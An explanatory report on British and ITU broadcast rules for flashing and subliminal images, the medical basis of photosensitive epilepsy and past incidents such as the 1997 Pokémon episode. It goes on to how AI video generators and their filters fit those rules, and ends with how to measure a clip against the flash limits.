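# Broadcast rules on subliminal and flashing images, and what they imply for generated video

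## Two kinds of broadcast rule, and how generated video differs from television

Television regulators restrict two kinds of image that can do harm within a second or less. Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, as can regular patterns. Subliminal images appear too briefly or faintly for viewers to be aware of them, and regulators worried that they might influence people without their knowledge. In the United Kingdom, both restrictions are in the Broadcasting Code of the communications regulator, Ofcom (2019). Rule 2.11 covers influence without awareness, and rule 2.12 covers photosensitive epilepsy.

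Both rules bind broadcasters, which have a licence, a schedule and staff who check programmes before they air. AI models can now turn a written request into a finished clip that can reach viewers without a broadcaster. The viewer's eyes and brain are the same in either case, so most of the differences are in how the video is made, checked and distributed.

### Frames, frame rate and luminance

A video is a series of still pictures, called frames, shown fast enough for viewers to see movement. The frame rate is the number of frames shown each second. British television has traditionally used 25 and cinema 24. At 24 frames a second, each frame stays on screen for about 42 milliseconds, and a ten-second clip has 240 frames.

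Luminance is the amount of light a screen gives off per unit area, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). White on an ordinary computer monitor is a few hundred cd/m², and black is almost zero. A video file stores numbers for each pixel, which the screen turns into light, so the same file is brighter on some televisions than on others. Calculating luminance from a file therefore requires an assumption about how the screen converts those numbers into light.

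A flash is a pair of opposing changes in luminance, up then down or down then up, large enough to count under regulators' limits. A cut from a night scene to a snowfield is therefore half a flash, and cutting back completes it. The shortest possible flash takes three frames (dark, bright, dark), or an eighth of a second at 24 frames a second.

### Three harms that can hide in the same clip

A ten-second clip of a quiet street at night could cause a seizure in some people with photosensitive epilepsy if the street lamps blink between dark and full brightness five times a second and their light fills most of the picture. Every viewer can see the blinking. The danger depends on how large the changes in luminance are, how fast they come and how much of the screen they cover, all of which software can measure without identifying what the picture shows. Rule 2.12 requires broadcasters to take precautions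 to keep the risk to viewers with photosensitive epilepsy low, and Ofcom puts the numerical limits in separate guidance.

Ofcom's rule 2.11 addresses a different concern from seizures, which is that an image might influence viewers who never noticed it. An example is the name of a soft drink shown very faintly in a single frame. The rule forbids techniques that exploit the possibility of conveying a message to viewers, or of "influencing their minds without their being aware, or fully aware". It specifies no duration or brightness, so a clip can't be checked against it by measurement. Whether such images have any effect is a separate question.

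In the final case, one frame is replaced with a photograph of a mutilated body, about as dark as the street in the surrounding frames. This is a brief harmful frame, meaning a harmful image that is on screen for one or a few frames and is visible in principle but easy to miss. Luminance hardly changes, so the clip would pass a test for flashes. Rule 2.11 doesn't clearly cover it either, because a viewer who half sees the body and is upset by it has not obviously received a message, and the frame may not be there to influence anyone.

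The closest rules are the general ones on harm and offence. Rule 2.3 requires broadcasters to ensure that the context justifies material which may cause offence, and Ofcom lists violence as an example. Rule 2.4 is narrower. It bars programmes that condone or glamorise violence and are likely to encourage people to copy it, so it probably doesn't cover a stray photograph of a corpse. Rule 2.3 can apply to a single frame, but a broadcaster still has to know that the frame is there. This was seldom the main difficulty in television, because someone had to insert the frame.

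The harms can overlap. A violent photograph on a white background, cut into a night scene every few frames, would also be a flashing hazard. But a checker who tests for one harm learns very little about the others.

### How a broadcaster answers for what it shows

In Britain, a channel accepts content standards as a condition of its broadcasting licence. Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set these standards for television and radio, and section 325 requires it to have procedures for complaints about them, as Ofcom's *Procedures for handling content standards and licensing investigations and sanctions* sets out. Ofcom's *TV Compliance Checklist*, for applicants and new licensees, places responsibility for compliance on the licensee.

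Under Ofcom's guidance, the person with general control of the service must hold that licence. In practice, this is whoever selects and schedules the programmes. The licence holder must have adequate arrangements for compliance, keep recordings of what was broadcast, and answer for the service as broadcast. Hiring another company to do the daily checking does not shift this responsibility, so a channel that buys a programme from one firm and pays another to test it for flashes is still answerable to Ofcom.

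Checking happens mostly before transmission. *What we do*, a page by the compliance team at the British telecoms company BT, describes a full compliance review of recorded programmes before they air. Live programmes can't be reviewed this way, so the team assesses the risks beforehand and has plans ready to reduce them. No reviewer can remove photographers' flashes from a live press conference in advance, for example. Rule 2.12 allows for such cases if following the guidance is not reasonably practicable and the broadcaster can show that the flashing is editorially justified. Viewers should then get a spoken warning at the start, with a text warning too if appropriate.

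Ofcom acts after a programme is broadcast and does not vet it in advance. Since 23 June 2025, viewers should complain within 20 working days of the broadcast, according to the law firm Wiggin. Ofcom can then investigate and impose sanctions, including a fine and, at worst, the loss of the licence. Without the recordings, nobody could count the flashes in a programme broadcast three weeks earlier.

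Ofcom can leave nearly all the checking to the channels because each channel chooses what it shows, has time to examine most of it, and could lose its licence.

### From prompt to clip

A video generator is an AI model, or a service built on one, that produces video on request. Several are available in late 2026. Google sells Gemini Omni Flash, which makes clips of three to ten seconds at 24 frames a second, according to the specification in Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, makes up to 30 seconds of video at a time, and Kuaishou began opening it to developers and businesses on 21 October 2026, according to 温 (2026) in *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线*. Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also makes clips of up to 30 seconds, according to Kobsik (2026) in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*.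 OpenAI's Sora, for a while the best-known generator, is no longer available. OpenAI closed the app in April 2026 and set 24 September as the end of developer access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

The companies publish little about how their newest models work. Google DeepMind describes Omni only as "transformer-based", meaning that it uses the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. Published research on other generators is more detailed, and the main steps are much the same from one generator to another.

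The user writes a prompt describing the clip they want. The service may change the prompt before generating any images. For example, 杨 (2026) reported in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* that Kling 4.0 expands the user's text and adds to it. A text encoder then turns the words into numbers that can steer the model.

Video generation begins with random noise. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a model that starts with a video that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps, handling many frames at a time. The prompt guides every step. All the frames in the clip take shape together, rather than being shot or drawn one after another.

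In most recent models, the noise is in a compressed version of the video, called a latent, rather than in frames. The model works on the latent, and a separate program, the decoder, turns it into pictures at the end. *RGBX-Next* (2026), a paper on rendering with such models, describes the usual arrangement, in which the latent is eight times smaller than the video in height and in width, and 4*k* + 1 frames become *k* + 1 positions in time. The experiments in *CorrFlow* (2026) use this arrangement with *k* = 20, so a video of 81 frames, each 480 by 832 pixels, becomes 21 positions of 60 by 104 points, with 16 numbers at each point. This reduces about 97 million numbers to about 2 million.

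After the first frame, each position in time represents four frames, or a sixth of a second at 24 frames a second. The decoder can still produce four different pictures from one position, so very short events remain possible, but no one composes an individual frame at any stage.

Some services add frames and detail later still. *SkyReels-V4* (2026), a technical report from Skywork AI, describes a model that makes a complete low-resolution clip along with a few sharp key frames. Other models then enlarge the clip and add frames between the existing ones, up to 32 frames a second for 15 seconds. A check of the low-resolution clip would therefore miss anything these later models add to the video that people will watch.

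### Why nobody need watch the result

*Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, Google's guide for developers, includes an example program of a few lines. It sends Google one sentence about a marble rolling along a track and saves the resulting video without opening the file. With a small change, the program could request a thousand clips and post them online before anyone had watched them.

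Automatic filters do check generated video. Google applies them to prompts and to finished videos, and blocks prompts that break its policies. Sora had classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) for violence, sexual material and other things, and these could stop a clip before the user saw it. These filters look for forbidden content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" but contains nothing on flashing or photosensitive epilepsy, though Google may still check for it. A filter also may not examine every frame. OpenAI reported that Sora's output classifiers for child safety scanned two frames per second, which leaves 22 of every 24 frames unexamined in a clip at 24 frames per second.

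The user may not know what to look for either. Omni Flash makes several shots from a prompt by default unless the user asks for one, so the user may not have chosen the cuts. Users can also ask for fast cuts. One sample prompt in Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* specifies 26 objects, one for each letter of the alphabet, at roughly nine frames each, or about 2.7 cuts a second. Two cuts make one flash, so even if every cut reversed the brightness of the whole screen, the clip would stay under the usual limit of three flashes a second. Another sample prompt specifies objects that light up in time with music, which could exceed the limit without the user intending it. With a dance track at 128 beats a minute and a light that pulses twice per beat, the video would have more than four flashes a second, if the pulses were bright and large enough to count.

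Quantity explains less of the difference between generated video and television than it seems to. China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025) reported that Kling had generated 200 million videos in a little over a year. If they averaged five seconds (an assumption, and today's clips can be much longer), that is about 32 years of footage, or what nearly thirty channels would broadcast around the clock over the same period. Regulators already deal with far more channels than that. But a channel fills its hours with programmes, many of them repeats, made by people who know roughly what is in them. The 200 million clips are separate items, and for most of them a person may have contributed only a sentence or two.

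### Provider, user and platform

With generated video, three parties share the work that a broadcaster does alone. The provider, the company that offers the generator, can train the model differently, filter prompts and test the output, but it does not know where a clip will end up. The user writes the prompt and decides whether to publish the clip. The platform, a service that shows video its users upload or make, shows the clip to an audience and may not know which model made it.

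In practice, the provider and the platform can be the same company. Google launched Omni in its Gemini app and on YouTube Shorts, and ByteDance added the earlier Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut. The newsletter article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* puts the potential audience at hundreds of millions of users, but notes that the feature is for paying users. Developers who build apps on a provider's model add another company to the chain. Some capable models are also free to download, including Wan 2.1, which was used in the *CorrFlow* experiments. When a user runs such a model at home, no provider checks the prompt or the result.

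None of these parties is in quite the same position as the licensee, who chooses the programme, can examine it, and is responsible for it under a licence. Each party's legal duties are a separate question from what it could do.

Some of the broadcast system should carry over easily. The size, speed and area of a flash can be measured from the frames, given an assumed screen, whether a camera or a model produced them. Other parts depend on things that aren't in the file. No software can tell from a clip whether its flashing is editorially justified, and someone has to add a warning at the start. The "context" in rule 2.3 includes the time of broadcast, the channel and what its audience expects, and a clip has none of these until somebody publishes it. Rule 2.11 is harder to place because it bans the use of certain techniques, and a generator could produce the same frame without anyone using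 a technique. Applying the broadcast system to generated video therefore means working out which parts depend on the broadcaster rather than the video, and who could do the broadcaster's job instead.

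## How flashing images trigger seizures, and how the rules came about

### From the screen to a seizure

In a seizure, large groups of nerve cells in the brain fire together when they would normally fire at different moments. In photosensitive epilepsy, something the person sees can trigger this. The usual result is a tonic-clonic seizure, in which the person loses consciousness, stiffens and then jerks. *Photosensitive Epilepsy and Image Safety* (Harding and Harding, 2007) reports that 79% of patients have this type. Most of the others have brief blank spells or isolated muscle jerks.

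The process begins in the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that handles what the eyes see. Many cells there have to respond both strongly and in step, according to *Visually sensitive seizures*, a review by Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) for the Epilepsy Foundation. Stripes that drift steadily across a screen, for example, cause discomfort and a large rise in blood flow to the visual cortex, but they don't provoke seizures, presumably because they fail to synchronise the cells.

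People with photosensitive epilepsy have an unusually excitable visual cortex, and the mechanisms that normally prevent large-scale synchronised firing may work poorly. Abnormal activity starts once synchronised firing covers more than a critical area of cortex, the size of which differs from person to person. Either half of the brain can reach that threshold independently. The activity can then spread from the back of the brain to the frontal lobes. In one set of brain scans that Fisher and colleagues describe, the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, became involved only when a tonic-clonic seizure followed. Researchers don't yet know why the activity spreads in some cases and dies out in others.

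### Why some images are more dangerous than others

Regular flashes make the cells fire in sync. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials* (Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher, 2025) reports that most photosensitive patients are sensitive to somewhere between 10 and 30 flashes a second. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) concludes from an earlier statistical model that the limit on flash rate appears to protect the most people, followed by the limits on luminance and area.

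Contrast affects how strongly the cells respond. With striped patterns, the risk rises in proportion to the logarithm of the contrast, so going from 10% to 20% contrast adds about as much risk as going from 40% to 80%.

A larger image involves more of the visual cortex, which is why it helps to sit further back. The centre of the view matters much more than the edges, because the brain devotes more cortex to it. Once flashing fills the central ten degrees, about the width of a fist at arm's length, enlarging it makes little difference. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, a review, includes a small experiment with eight patients in which a large television was more provocative than a small one at the same distance. Covering one eye also helps, since 67% of patients in Harding and Harding's account showed no sensitivity when they used only one. Closing both eyes generally doesn't help, because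 bright light passes through the eyelids and spreads across the retina.

Deep red is a special case because it can provoke a response with hardly any change in luminance. The standard explanation is that long-wavelength red light excites only one of the eye's three types of colour-sensing cell, called cones, and so avoids the inhibitory signals that the other two would produce. The evidence is mixed. Early laboratory work found no significant difference between colours of equal luminance. A later reanalysis, which Jordan and Vanderheiden discuss, found that the distance between the two alternating colours accounted for 75% of the variation in patients' responses. If that is right, switching between red and blue is dangerous partly because the colours are so far apart, and a rule about red alone could miss other dangerous pairs.

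Stripes can trigger seizures without any flashing. The first published case, in 1953, was a boy who had seizures when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie. Patients are most sensitive to about two to four pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of vision, and to stripes that reverse or oscillate 10 to 20 times a second. The advice on drifting stripes is less consistent. Harding, Wilkins and colleagues wrote in *Photic- and Pattern-induced Seizures* (2005) that drifting stripes on television seemed about as risky as stationary ones, but two years later Harding and Harding called them harmless.

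### What the laboratory test measures

To test for photosensitivity, a technician flashes a lamp at the patient while recording an electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity picked up by electrodes on the scalp. In the standard procedure, the lamp starts at one flash a second and goes up in steps to 20. It then jumps to 60 and comes down through 50 and 40 to 25. At each rate, the patient keeps their eyes open for five seconds and then closes them for five. The technician looks for a photoparoxysmal response, a burst of abnormal waves that the flashes provoke.

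The shares below come from Harding and colleagues for the two lowest rates, and from Harding and Harding for the rest.

| Flashes per second | Photosensitive patients who respond |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 16 to 20 | Highest sensitivity |
| 50 | 49% |
| 60 | 15% |
| More than 65 | None found |

The figures for 3 and 10 flashes a second come from a study of 170 patients, and they explain why British regulators chose three flashes a second as an acceptably small risk. The percentages are shares of people already known to be photosensitive, so 3% corresponds to a tiny fraction of an audience. Video at 24 frames a second can produce at most 12 flashes a second, by switching between light and dark on every frame. That is below the most dangerous rates but above the rate at which 65% of these patients respond.

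Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* that an abnormal response is neither a seizure nor a diagnosis of epilepsy. In a study that Fisher and colleagues cite, 8.3% of 743 healthy children had an abnormal response. Among 13,658 applicants for British aircrew jobs, 44 had abnormal activity only during the flashes, and one had a convulsion. Danish tests of 5,893 would-be pilots found 128 abnormal results and four seizures.

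Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher, however, regard the response itself as a very mild seizure. They cite an experiment in which every child was slower at a simple movement task while the abnormal waves lasted, and a study of 36 patients in which only about half noticed the muscle jerks the flashes caused. If they are right, people have more visually triggered seizures than they report.

A normal EEG doesn't rule out a seizure in front of a screen either. Of 35 people who had a seizure while playing a video game, only 52% showed the abnormal response when tested. A table like the one above would also be hard to produce for seizures themselves, because the technician stops the lamp at signs that one is building. The flash limits therefore depend heavily on the EEG response as a substitute for seizures, and researchers measured that response with lamps much brighter than a television.

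### How many people are at risk

In their review, Fisher and colleagues estimate that flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people. At that rate, an audience of a million would include about 250 such people, if it were typical of the population. The estimate goes back to English studies from the 1990s. Fisher and colleagues warn that the true figure may be higher. Such studies mostly find people who went to a doctor, and miss anyone who has never seen an image that would trigger a seizure, as well as many people whose seizures are too brief to notice.

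A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Photosensitive epilepsy affects around 3% of people with epilepsy, according to *Photosensitive epilepsy* (2021), a factsheet from the charity Epilepsy Scotland. About 50 million people worldwide have epilepsy, so that is 1.5 million people, or roughly 1 in 5,000 of the world's population. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, a paper on 31 Chinese children, gives a much higher estimate of 10% to 20% of children with epilepsy. Age explains part of the gap, and the definition may explain another part, since studies that count abnormal EEG responses find them in 0.6% to 30% of people with epilepsy.

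Newer research has done little to narrow this range. Jordan and Vanderheiden still used 1 in 4,000 in 2024. In *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (November 2026), Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri wrote that the field still lacked good data on screen exposure and seizure risk from studies that follow children forward in time.

Teenagers and older children are most at risk. Harding and Harding reported 1.1 new cases a year per 100,000 people in Britain, but 5.7 per 100,000 among those aged 7 to 19. The condition is about twice as common in females as in males. It runs in families and is especially common in some forms of epilepsy, such as juvenile myoclonic epilepsy, which causes sudden jerks. Many people keep it for life. Harding and Harding found that only a quarter of patients lost their sensitivity in their twenties and thirties. Fisher and colleagues, however, consider the study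 behind that figure hard to interpret because it included many members of the same families.

### The British advertisement of 1993

Doctors had known since the 1950s that television could trigger seizures, but the first broadcasting rules came after a 1993 British commercial for Pot Noodle, an instant snack made by Golden Wonder. The commercial caused seizures in three people, according to Harding and Harding. Fisher and colleagues add that one person died. Harding and Harding don't mention a death, and neither do Jordan and Vanderheiden, who report three or more seizures, so the death is best treated as unconfirmed.

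The Independent Television Commission (ITC), which regulated commercial television until Ofcom replaced it, issued guidance in November 1994 and revised it in 1999 and 2001. Its *Guidance Note for Licensees on Flashing Images and Regular Patterns in Television* (2001) acknowledges that the ITC could not eliminate the risk. European television sets of the period redrew the picture 50 times a second, in a way that added a flicker of 25 times a second. Broadcasters could not prevent this flicker, but they could control the flashing and patterns in their programmes, so the ITC restricted those.

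The ITC could draw on broader evidence for its 2001 revision. *Characterizing the Flashing Television Images that Precipitate Seizures* (Binnie, Emmett and colleagues, 2002) combined clinical studies with statistics on ordinary broadcasts and with sequences that viewers had linked to seizures. The evidence from these sequences was anecdotal, but it came from real programmes, whereas the clinical experiments had mostly varied one feature at a time and kept the others at highly provocative levels.

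### The Pokémon broadcast of 1997

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which large areas of red and blue alternated about 12 times a second. Changing colour on every frame at 24 frames a second produces this rate. Most accounts give the length of the sequence as four seconds, though *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* gives it as six. The difference in luminance was only about 25 cd/m², not much above the smallest change that counts as a flash under the British guidance.

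Harding and Harding report that 685 people were admitted to hospital and that 560 of them had definite seizures. Of those 560, about 425 (76%) had never had a seizure before. Later papers are sometimes less precise about these numbers. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe the 685 as hospital visits by children, which need not mean admissions, and *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* counts all 685 as having had seizures. The 76% figure also appears in *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, an unrelated case report.

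*Photosensitive fits elicited by TV animation* (1998) supports the distinction between seizures and other symptoms. It describes 20 patients aged 6 to 30 who fell ill after the programme. Thirteen had a convulsion, and the other seven had different symptoms, mainly nausea or vomiting. When doctors tested the patients with patterns and flashing light, 12 of the 20 showed the abnormal EEG response.

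Far more people felt ill than went to hospital. Radford and Bartholomew, in *Pokémon Contagion*, put the number at more than 12,000 children and argue that most of them had mass anxiety, which alarming news reports set off after a relatively small number of genuine seizures. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite an official report in which over 10% of all viewers had symptoms such as headache or dizziness. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing, because 12,000 is 10% of only 120,000 viewers, an implausibly small audience for a popular prime-time programme. News programmes also showed the clip again that evening, and more people then sought medical help, so the images, as well as the reports about them, could have caused some of the later cases. None of this casts much doubt on the 560, because Radford and Bartholomew's argument concerns the thousands of others.

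Researchers investigating the role of red light visited the homes of 13 photosensitive children. They found that the children who had had seizures during the episode had televisions that gave off more long-wavelength red light than the others' did. The sample was small, but the result fits laboratory work in which dim, deep-red flicker revealed sensitivity in apparently healthy young people. It also means the same broadcast was more dangerous on some sets than on others.

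### Japanese and international rules

Japanese broadcasters adopted guidelines in 1998 that resembled the British ones but also covered red flashes, which other guidelines later added. Japanese engineers also built a filter for the television set that reduced rapid flicker, and it prevented the abnormal EEG response in 11 photosensitive patients.

A filter lets everyone else watch the original pictures. Harding and Harding objected that people have to know they are photosensitive before they can protect themselves, and three-quarters of those who had seizures during the *Pokémon* episode had had no warning. This remains the main argument for checking the video rather than relying on the viewer. It applies less to a filter switched on in every set, but that would blur the picture for everybody.

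The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published its first recommendation on the subject, *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television*, in 2005. The recommendation itself only encouraged broadcasters to make programme producers aware of the risk. The ITU repeated the British limits on flashes almost word for word in an appendix, but left out the British numerical limits on striped patterns. It wanted measures that were proportionate, and simple enough for producers without technical training. It also suggested advising viewers to sit at least two metres from the screen in a well-lit room.

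The United States had no comparable rule in 2005, apart from requirements for flashing fire alarms. In a paper that year, Harding and colleagues set out what an Epilepsy Foundation workshop had agreed on. They adapted the British limits and offered them as an expert consensus rather than as guidelines.

### Whether seizures fell afterwards

Wilkins, Emmett and Harding (2005), in *Characterizing the patterned images that precipitate seizures and optimizing guidelines to prevent them*, state that the guidelines reduced the incidence of seizures in Britain and Japan. Others are more cautious. Jordan and Vanderheiden write that where regulators enforce the rules, there has been "some success" in reducing complaints and cases. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* mentions only an association, and only for Japan. Much of this literature comes from a small group of specialists who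 helped to write the rules, and Harding declared a financial relationship with a company that makes equipment for screening broadcasts.

The most direct evidence is a Japanese study in the journal *Neurology* from March 2004. According to Fisher and colleagues, it suggested that the guidelines had reduced the number of people who had their first seizure while watching television. First seizures are sensible to count because the rules are meant to protect people who don't know they are at risk. But a fall after 1998 could have other causes. The *Pokémon* episode was an extreme event, so numbers would probably have dropped after it even if broadcasters had done nothing. Parents who had seen the news may also have kept their children further from the screen.

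Older television sets used cathode ray tubes, which flickered as they redrew the picture. In a study of 163 people with a history of light-induced seizures, 59% had abnormal EEG activity with a television that refreshed 50 times a second, compared with 29% at 100 times a second. Modern flat screens have largely removed this hazard, and *Reflex Epilepsy*, a review, describes LCD and plasma screens as less likely to cause seizures for this reason.

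This explanation works better for Britain than for Japan. About half of photosensitive patients (49%) are sensitive to the 50 refreshes a second of older British sets, but only 15% are sensitive to the 60 a second of Japanese sets. The Japanese study also came out before flat screens had replaced most older televisions. New screens therefore probably explain little of any early fall in Japan, but could explain much of a later fall in Britain. A comparison with similar countries that had no rules would help separate the causes, but none of these papers cites one.

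Using a statistical model, Binnie and colleagues reached a more optimistic estimate. If programmes followed the 2001 guidance, only 0.1% of the people who would respond to the most provocative flicker on a 60-inch television would still be at risk. The model assumes that flash rate, luminance and area act independently. About 3% of photosensitive patients respond at the limit for rate, and Jordan and Vanderheiden give the corresponding estimates as 7% for luminance and 39% for area. Multiplying the three gives about 0.08%, close to the published result.

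That calculation seems to describe a video exactly at all three limits. A sequence breaks the guidance only if it exceeds all of them. Bright flashes at the most dangerous rate would pass if they covered slightly less than a quarter of the screen, and on the same estimates they could still affect 39% of the people who are sensitive to a full screen of flashing. Very few programmes are likely to contain such a sequence, so the average risk from compliant television may well be tiny, but the risk from the worst video that passes is much larger.

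Dangerous images continued to appear after older television sets were replaced. In 2007, thirty people complained of seizures after British television showed a promotional film for the London Olympics that clearly exceeded the limits, although nobody verified the seizures medically. More recently, people reported seizures in cinemas showing the animated film *Incredibles 2*, and Disney-Pixar issued a warning and re-edited the sequences responsible. Cinema had usually been safer than television because its pictures were dimmer, but the seizures that Fisher and colleagues describe happened in cinemas with newer, brighter screens.

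## Measuring a sequence against the flash limits

The ITU published its current limits in November 2023 as recommendation BT.1702-3. A sequence breaks them if more than three flashes occur within any one second and together cover more than 25% of the screen. Before counting flashes, a checker has to work out how bright each part of the picture will be and which changes in brightness are large enough to count.

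### From code values to luminance

A video file stores the brightness of each pixel as a code value. In 10-bit video, black is 64 and white is 940. In ordinary 8-bit files, black is usually 16 and white is 235, a quarter of the 10-bit values.

For standard dynamic range (SDR) video, the ordinary kind, the ITU assumes a screen on which white has a luminance of 200 cd/m². The code value *D* first becomes a fraction of the range from black to white:

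*V* = (*D* − 64) / 876

The luminance is then 200 multiplied by *V* to the power 2.4, a formula that reproduces the figures in the ITU's table. A code value of 500 is almost halfway between black and white, but its luminance is 37.5 cd/m², less than a fifth of white's.

High dynamic range (HDR) video can be much brighter than standard dynamic range video. Its two main formats are Hybrid Log-Gamma (HLG) and Perceptual Quantisation (PQ), and the same code value represents a different brightness in each.

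| 10-bit code value | SDR (cd/m²) | HLG (cd/m²) | PQ (cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| 500 | 37.5 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| 640 | 73.1 | 117.2 | 418.9 |
| 940 (white) | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Measuring a PQ file as if it were SDR would put code value 640 at less than a fifth of its real luminance. Some generators, including Kling 4.0, already offer HDR, so a checker needs to identify a clip's format before measuring it.

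### Which changes count

If the darker state is below 160 cd/m², a change of 20 cd/m² or more counts. In SDR, going from code value 500 to 640 raises luminance by 35.6 cd/m², so it counts.

At 160 cd/m² and above, the ITU uses a relative measure, and only for HDR video. This is the Michelson contrast, the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum:

(*L*high − *L*low) / (*L*high + *L*low)

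A change counts if the contrast is more than 1/17, which means the brighter state must be more than an eighth brighter than the darker one (*L*high > 9/8 × *L*low). From 400 cd/m², the threshold is 450, so flicker between 400 and 440 doesn't count, even though a change half that size would be enough in a darker picture. From 160 cd/m², the threshold is 180, a difference of 20, so both rules give the same threshold there.

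The main text of the recommendation gives the threshold as "more than" 1/17, but a later note gives it as 1/17 "or more", so it is unclear whether a change from 400 to exactly 450 counts. Few real measurements would be precise enough for this to matter.

The second rule's restriction to HDR matters more. An SDR picture that flickers between 165 and 200 cd/m² contains no flashes under the recommendation, because its darker state is too bright for the first rule and the second doesn't apply. In an HDR programme, the same flicker would count, because a rise from 165 cd/m² reaches the threshold at about 186.

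The limits don't specify how quickly a change has to happen. Suppose a clip passes through code value 580 (56.2 cd/m²) for one frame on its way between 500 and 640. The steps are 18.7 and 17.0 cd/m², so a check that compares only neighbouring frames finds no flash. Measuring from the darkest point to the brightest gives the full 35.6 cd/m², but this method would also count a lamp that brightens over three-quarters of a second, which doesn't look like a flash. Jordan and Vanderheiden propose a working limit of 66 ms for each change, which they take to cover one or two frames at 24 frames a second. They found no experiments on photosensitive patients that would settle the figure.

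### Saturated red

A change to or from a saturated red is potentially harmful whatever its luminance. The ITU doesn't define saturated red, and acknowledges that checkers will probably need a more explicit definition. The usual one comes from an international standard, ISO 9241-391, and from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)* sets two conditions. One of the two colours must satisfy

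*R* / (*R* + *G* + *B*) ≥ 0.8

where *R*, *G* and *B* are the amounts of red, green and blue light. The two colours must also be more than 0.2 apart on a standard chromaticity diagram, a map of colours that ignores brightness.

The second condition is fairly new. Older versions of WCAG instead calculated (*R* − *G* − *B*) × 320 for each colour, treated negative results as zero, and counted any difference above 20. For example, Jordan and Vanderheiden list values for pure red and a reddish orange. The old formula gives 320 and 241, so switching between the two colours counted as a red flash. It no longer does, because they are only 0.14 apart on the chromaticity diagram. Older software may therefore report red failures that the current rule would not produce.

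The current rule also counts flicker between a very dark red and dark grey as red flashing, though most viewers would hardly notice it. This happens because the diagram ignores brightness, so a red that gives off less than 3 cd/m² occupies the same point as the brightest red. Jordan and Vanderheiden think a minimum luminance would be reasonable, but there is no research on where to set it.

### Area and rate

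The area limit applies to the combined area of everything that flashes at the same time. Two lamps that each fill 15% of the screen and blink together cover 30%, which is over the limit.

The limit applies to the displayed screen, which can show slightly less than the full picture in the file. The ITU allows for televisions that cut off about 3.5% of the width or height. A flash that covers 24% of the picture in the file can therefore exceed 25% of what viewers see, if none of the flash is cut off.

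The rate limit is three flashes, or six changes in luminance, in any one second. As an exception, successive flashes of any brightness or area are acceptable if their leading edges (when each flash begins) are at least 334 ms apart on systems that refresh 60 times a second, or 360 ms apart on systems that refresh 50 times a second.

Jordan and Vanderheiden interpret this exception generously enough to allow two quick flashes, a half-second pause and two more quick flashes. The wording doesn't clearly support this, since all four flashes could fall within one second and only the middle gap is long enough. They would prefer to drop the exception, because the experiments behind the limits used flashes at a constant rate and provide no evidence about uneven ones.

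### A worked example at 24 frames a second

If half the screen in an SDR clip alternates between code values 500 and 640, each change is 35.6 cd/m² and the darker state is well below 160 cd/m², so every change counts. The flashing area is twice the limit, so whether the clip passes depends only on how often the picture switches.

If the clip switches every three frames, a change comes every 125 ms. That makes eight changes, or four flashes, a second, so the clip fails.

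If it switches every four frames, a change comes every 167 ms, which is six changes or three flashes a second. This looks like a pass, because the limit is *more than* three. But the limit applies to any one-second period, and the changes fall at these times:

0, 167, 333, 500, 667, 833 and 1,000 ms

A window that starts exactly on the first change ends exactly on the seventh. Counting the changes at both ends gives seven, or three and a half flashes, which Jordan and Vanderheiden treat as a potential failure. Counting the change at only one end gives six, and the clip passes. In software, the first method keeps the last 25 frame-to-frame comparisons and the second keeps the last 24.

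A flash is a pair of changes, so seven changes contain only three complete flashes. A checker who counts only complete flashes would pass the clip with either window. The three-frame version fails however the checker counts, because it has eight changes even when the window leaves out one end.

The clip narrowly misses the exception for widely spaced flashes. The leading edges are eight frames apart, or 333.3 ms, which is 0.7 ms short of the required 334 ms. That figure is probably rounded from 333.7 ms, the length of ten frames at 29.97 frames a second, the traditional television rate in countries such as the United States and Japan. If so, the exception was meant to allow three evenly spaced flashes a second, and the clip should pass. But a program that compares 333.3 with 334 will still not apply the exception.

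The clip does worse on European television, which has traditionally shown 24-frame films at 25 frames a second. The leading edges are then 320 ms apart, below the 360 ms threshold that applies there. Seven changes take 960 ms and fit inside a second, so the choice of window no longer matters.

An editor can avoid these problems by adding one frame to each cycle, for example by keeping the picture bright for four frames and dark for five. The leading edges are then 375 ms apart at 24 frames a second and 360 ms apart at 25, which satisfies the exception on either system. No one-second window contains more than six changes, even counting changes at both ends of the window.

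The ITU acknowledges that results depend on how a checker measures, and offers only an example framework for a common method. Two competent checkers can therefore disagree about a clip this close to the limit, so a report of a pass or fail should include the measurement window and the counting rule.

### Flashing that lasts more than five seconds

The ITU warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk even if it complies with the limits, because the risk of a seizure may build up over time. This warning would apply to a ten-second clip of the four-frame version of the example, which would have 30 flashes, all at the permitted rate.

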